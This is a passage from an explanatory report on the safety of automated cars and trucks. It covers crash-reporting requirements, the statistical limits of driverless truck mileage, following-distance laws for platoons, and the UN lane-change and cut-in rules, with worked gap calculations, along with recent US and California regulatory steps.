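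These incidents don't prove that the new style was at fault, since a car on any setting can misread a stopped bus. "Assertive" covers two kinds of behavior that are better considered separately. Taking a gap that meets the safety formula, even though the car behind must ease off, slightly delays someone else. Passing a stopped school bus or entering a gap that is too short removes a margin that protects people. An operator can reasonably adjust the first kind to suit the city, but nobody has a good reason to adjust the second.

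Waymo's cars drove mainly on city streets until November 2025, when the company opened freeway trips to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area. Cars need more room to yield at highway speed, and misjudging a gap leads to a more severe collision.

### What the crash records contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or Level 2 assistance if the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports don't include the miles the vehicles drove, so crash rates can't be calculated from them alone. A company with many cars and careful records will look worse than one with few cars and poor records. NHTSA narrowed this requirement in June 2025, and makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash solely because a car was towed.

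The order covers only crashes, so nobody reports cut-ins that make another driver brake hard but end without contact, even though an assertive setting would produce more of them. It also leaves out Level 1 systems, so platoons like Peloton's or HelmUK's would not appear in the data.

In a published study, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities and found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The difference is large enough to be strong evidence about intersections. But the study left out freeways, and the cars drove most of those miles before the report on their more assertive style.

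Driverless trucks have covered too few miles to give a useful crash rate. Paxton puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026, presumably counting only miles without a driver, since its supervised trucks had already covered three million by the spring of 2025. American trucks have about 500,000 police-reported crashes a year in some 330 billion miles, or about one every 650,000 miles. Even if Aurora had no crashes in its 440,000 miles, its true rate could be as high as one every 147,000 miles. It would need about two million miles without a crash to show that its trucks were safer than average, and hundreds of millions to show the same for fatal crashes.

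Companies therefore rely on a "safety case", a structured collection of claims and evidence that the truck is safe on a defined route. Kodiak reported that 93 percent of its safety case was materially complete at the end of August 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking notes that this is the company's own measure of its progress, not an independent rating. The unfinished part could include the evidence on how the truck handles cut-ins.

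### Rules on following distance

Laws on following distance can make even a safe platoon illegal. In the United States, each state sets its own rule. Some specify a distance, and many require one that is "reasonable and prudent". Switkes counted 18 states that had changed or clarified their laws since 2016 to allow commercial platooning, and eight more that allowed limited use or tests. A platoon crossing the country would therefore have had to widen its gaps at some state borders. Germany requires heavy trucks on motorways to keep 50 m apart above 50 km/h, so EDDI's trucks could drive 15 to 21 m apart only as an exception.

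Two-lane roads may need their own rules, because drivers there have to overtake in the oncoming lane. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026), a report for American road authorities, treats long platoons on these roads as a major hazard. If three 22 m trucks drive at 25 m/s with 15 m gaps, a car that overtakes them at 30 m/s, with 25 m to spare at each end, spends 29 seconds in the oncoming lane, compared with 14 seconds for one truck. With oncoming traffic at 25 m/s, the driver needs to see a clear road for 1.6 km instead of 0.8 km.

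### Rules on lane changes

Many countries, including those of the European Union and Japan, but not the United States, apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation 79 covers steering systems, including those that change lanes when the driver signals. It forbids the manoeuvre if the vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane is closer than

(*v* − *w*) × 0.4 + (*v* − *w*)²/(2 × 3) + *w* × 1

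where *v* is the speed of the approaching vehicle and *w* that of the car changing lanes, in metres per second. The approaching driver gets 0.4 seconds to react, brakes at no more than 3 m/s², and ends up a full second behind.

With *v* = 30 and *w* = 25 m/s, the minimum is 31 m, whereas the safe-gap formula required 53 m. Unlike that formula, the UN rule assumes that the car in front keeps its speed. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² just after pulling in, and the driver behind takes a second to react and brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 11 m/s (40 km/h). The UN rule is closer to MOBIL's limit on how hard the new follower must brake. It limits the inconvenience a lane change may cause and leaves rare emergencies to the drivers.

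Regulation 157 covers systems that drive by themselves in a motorway lane. Since an amendment took effect in 2023, it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time-to-collision in seconds exceeds the speed difference in m/s divided by 12, plus 0.35. For a difference of 10 m/s this is 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. Under the regulation, a crash at a shorter distance may be unavoidable. The regulation also requires a car to keep a time gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 27 m, which rules out close platooning.

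### Recent moves in Washington and California

The United States has no equivalent of these regulations, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Lockridge reports that in September 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a strategy with plans for driverless-truck rules, interstate freight corridors and federal safety standards. The department was still working on the regulations in October, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

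California had kept heavy automated trucks off its roads. In August 2026 it began issuing test permits, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first recipients, while the Teamsters union sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*).

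The state has also dealt with the problem the San Bruno police ran into. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has let officers send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, for example by making an illegal U-turn or an unsafe lane change. The notices don't cover a car that lawfully refuses to let another vehicle into its lane.
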